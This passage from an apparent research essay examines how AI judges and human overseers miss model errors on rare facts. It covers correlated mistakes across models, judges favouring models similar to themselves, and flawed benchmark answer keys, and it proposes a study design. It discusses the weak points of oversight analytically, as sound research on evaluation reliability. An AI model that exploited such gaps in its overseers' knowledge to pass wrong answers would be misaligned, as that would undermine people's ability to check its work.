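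Krumdick and colleagues did not sort their questions by how often the material appears in text, so their result applies to rare knowledge only by inference. Models can answer fewer questions about rare facts, so they will more often have to judge answers without knowing the correct one. The models used as judges also date from 2024. Newer models can answer more questions, but that doesn't show that they judge better on questions they can't answer.

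A judge that has the right answer only needs to compare two texts. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model judge given the correct answers agreed with a human on 98.0% of replies to questions with one answer and 99.3% of replies to questions with several. Specialist essays are harder to grade. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took a Polish exam in public procurement law, and another model's grades differed substantially from those of human examiners. The examiners warned that the essays looked legitimate until read carefully.

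A judge who doesn't know a rare language can rely on a translator, as Shaw and colleagues relied on native speakers of Kanuri. But the translator must then have the rare knowledge that the judge lacks.

Human overseers can also be swayed by the machine they are checking. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment in which people who saw a machine's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. Asking people for their own view first would avoid this, but they can't have a view on a fact they know nothing about, such as the founding year of a village clinic they have never heard of.

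### Why a gap in knowledge compounds

Suppose a model answers a share e of questions wrongly. The overseer knows the answers to a share k of the questions and catches every mistake on those. On the rest, it accepts a wrong answer with probability a. If the two know unrelated sets of facts, the share of all answers that are wrong and get past the overseer is

e(1 − k)a.

If the model and the overseer know exactly the same facts, the overseer can't answer any of the questions the model gets wrong, and the share is ea. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the overseer knows as much as the model and accepts half of the wrong answers it can't judge.

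| Facts | Model's errors | Missed errors, unrelated knowledge | Missed errors, same knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Rare | 40% | 8% | 20% |

The model makes eight times as many errors on rare facts as on common ones. If the overseer's knowledge is unrelated to the model's, 64 times as many errors get past the overseer, because it also knows less about rare facts. Such an overseer cuts missed errors by a factor of 20 for common facts but only 2.5 for rare ones.

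A human overseer of specialist work may also know far less than the model. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 *TheoPhysEval* problems with web search and 46 without it. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, so Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature.

An overseer that knows less overall can still be useful if it knows different things. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained four smaller models on the correct answers for each of 15 language tasks, then trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the smaller models' answers. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. A larger model gained more when its errors differed more from those of the smaller model that taught it. The initial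 training made the smaller models more accurate than the larger ones were at the start, so the experiment doesn't show how well an overseer can teach or check a model that already knows more about the task.

### When two models make the same mistake

Goel and colleagues also measured whether different models make the same mistakes. On a multiple-choice question, two models' agreement is the probability that they would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. The researchers average this over all questions and compare it with chance:

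similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

For two models that are each 70% accurate on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.52, the sum of 0.7 × 0.7 for the right option and 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 for the wrong ones. If their observed agreement is 0.64, their similarity is 0.25, compared with zero for unrelated models.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar errors. Errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

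Judges also favored models that resembled them. Nine models graded free-text answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5 72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the judge's scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. This doesn't establish that similarity caused the higher scores, and the questions mostly test problem-solving, not rare facts.

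*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives a more encouraging result for rare facts. Using 400 questions from the two tiers just below its hardest, it measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so 56% of the time. For pairs of models from different developers that both got at least ten of the same questions wrong, the median rate was zero and the mean was 2%.

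Some newer models also make mostly different mistakes from the same developer's earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave the same wrong answer to about 3 of the 33 questions that both missed. But models from different developers can make similar mistakes. GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave the same wrong answer to about 8 of the 21 that both missed. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched several other companies' models 36% to 50% of the time, possibly because Baidu trained it on other models' output. Many of these counts are small, so the figures for individual pairs are uncertain.

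The format of the questions probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A multiple-choice question may have one tempting wrong option that many models choose, while a guess at a founding year could be any of hundreds of years. Two unrelated models that give the same year are therefore probably right. If each model knows 40% of a set of rare facts and guesses the rest, and their knowledge is unrelated, both are right on 16% of the facts and both are wrong on 36%. If they give the same wrong answer on 2% of the facts they both get wrong, about 96% of the answers they agree on are correct. Two versions of one model that know the same facts and share half their wrong answers would agree more often, but only 57% of those shared answers would be correct.

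This check leaves a lot of work, because the unrelated models would disagree on 83% of the facts and disagreement doesn't show which of them is right. Krumdick and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o its own answer as the reference made it a worse judge of answers to questions it had got wrong, lowering κ from 0.30 to 0.16. The check also misses mistakes that both models learned from the only page on a subject.

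Asking several models for a verdict is less informative than asking each for its own answer. A verdict is either "right" or "wrong", so two judges that are both mistaken always agree. According to the blog post *9 Judges, 2 Votes*, Guneet Kohli at Apple found that a panel of nine leading models was worth only about two independent judges. A standard formula for n judges whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another is

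independent votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

By this formula, nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44.

### When the answer key is wrong

An overseer who uses an answer key relies on its author being right. GPT-4 had written the reference answers to the 40 math and reasoning questions that Krumdick and colleagues took from an existing test. They found that 15 of those answers were wrong or had invalid reasoning. They also gave judges deliberately altered keys. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average κ was 0.69 with a correct human key, 0.46 with no key and 0.21 with a wrong one.

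A correct answer key is harder to write for rare facts. An audit of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that 33% to 46% of candidate questions about various types of obscure Wikidata facts failed a separate web check. These figures are for the candidates rather than the final set of questions, and a true statement may also fail the check if no other page confirms it.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* introduces ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. The researchers started with web pages that a standard quality filter would discard and used a model to find contradictory pairs. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27. They kept a question only if they found independent, authoritative support for each answer and human reviewers approved it.

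The models had to give every documented answer from memory. Kimi K3 did best, giving all of them for 52.4% of the questions and only some for 45.3%. On the remaining 2.4%, it gave a wrong answer or none of the documented ones. A test with only one date in its key could mark many of the incomplete answers wrong, even though a good source supports them. Documented answers can still be false. Sources give two birth dates for Mother Teresa, for example, and at most one can be right. The questions cover only disputed facts, so they don't show how common such disputes are among rare facts in general.

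Physics tests show how much a bad answer key can distort scores. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions from six tests. Of 308 apparent model errors, 194 came from flawed questions or keys, 95 from faulty grading and 19 from the model. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key wrote the same quantity as √6·P/18. The table gives the share of questions the physicists found flawed.

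| Test | Source of the questions | Questions | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | Mostly existing exercises | 100 | 13% |
| UGPhysics | Existing exercises | 100 | 18% |
| PRISM-Physics | Existing exercises | 100 | 26% |
| CritPt | New, by specialists | 56 | 38% |
| HLE-Physics | New, by specialists | 202 | 43% |
| CMT-Benchmark | New, by specialists | 50 | 60% |

The specialists' questions had more flaws, perhaps because few people had checked them before, whereas textbook readers report mistakes. Part of the difference comes from how the questions were reviewed. The physicists looked at every question in CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, but in HLE-Physics and the three sets of exercises they looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Comparing those four sets with each other is therefore fairer. But the specialists' questions are also harder, and Ansari and colleagues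 did not measure how rarely the questions' subjects appear in text.

*TheoPhysEval* had the same problem on a smaller scale. Chandra and colleagues marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected their solutions, all of these answers turned out to be right. The review began with answers that didn't match the key, so it could not reveal cases where Astra and an expert had made the same mistake.

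A few wrong labels can matter a lot if they fall on rare cases. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) compared a formal version of Korea's rules for small and medium-sized companies with official classifications. An audit found that about 2% of the labels were wrong. Correcting them changed overall agreement only from 89.2% to 89.1%, but they included the labels that decide how to read a disputed 2014 provision.

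Unsolved problems have no answer key. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tests models on 82 open questions in mathematics and theoretical physics. It cautions that evaluators may make the same errors, so their agreement doesn't show how often they accept a wrong solution or reject a right one. Formal proofs and repeated calculations provide additional evidence because they depend less on an evaluator's opinion.

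### Separating frequency from difficulty

These studies give good reasons to expect more missed errors on rare material, but rare questions also tend to be harder. To show that frequency itself matters, a study would need to compare equally difficult questions with different frequencies. It could show overseers wrong answers and fit

log-odds of accepting a wrong answer = α + β log₁₀ n + γd,

where n is the number of relevant training documents and d is the difficulty. If β is clearly below zero, overseers accept more wrong answers about rarer facts of the same difficulty.

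The result depends on how the study measures difficulty. If d is the share of models that answer a question correctly, β may be near zero even if frequency matters a lot, because rarity itself makes a question harder for models. A better measure would be how long a person with good sources needs to check the answer. The study should also separate facts that the overseer can look up from those it must judge from memory, since search could remove much of the effect.

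Invented facts would give the clearest test. Researchers could make up thousands of birthplaces, as Allen-Zhu and Li did, and randomly choose which appear once in a model's training text and which appear a thousand times. The facts would then be equally difficult apart from their frequency. The trained model could judge whether statements about them are true, without a search tool. The invented programming languages that Sharma and Chopra suggest could test skills in the same way.

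Such a study should record how often the overseer accepts wrong answers separately from how often it accepts right ones, because an overseer that accepts everything would score well on overall accuracy if the model is usually right. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a way to estimate both rates and let them differ between groups of answers, which could be grouped by how often the knowledge is discussed online. If the overseer accepts 20% of wrong answers in one group and 30% in another, the study would need about 290 wrong answers from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

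Three existing studies measure parts of this relation, but none measured how often overseers accept wrong answers about facts that are equally difficult but differ in frequency. Krumdick and colleagues grouped questions by whether the judge could answer them, and Goel and colleagues compared errors across levels of difficulty. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* sorted facts by obscurity but did not test how well models judge answers to questions they can't answer themselves.
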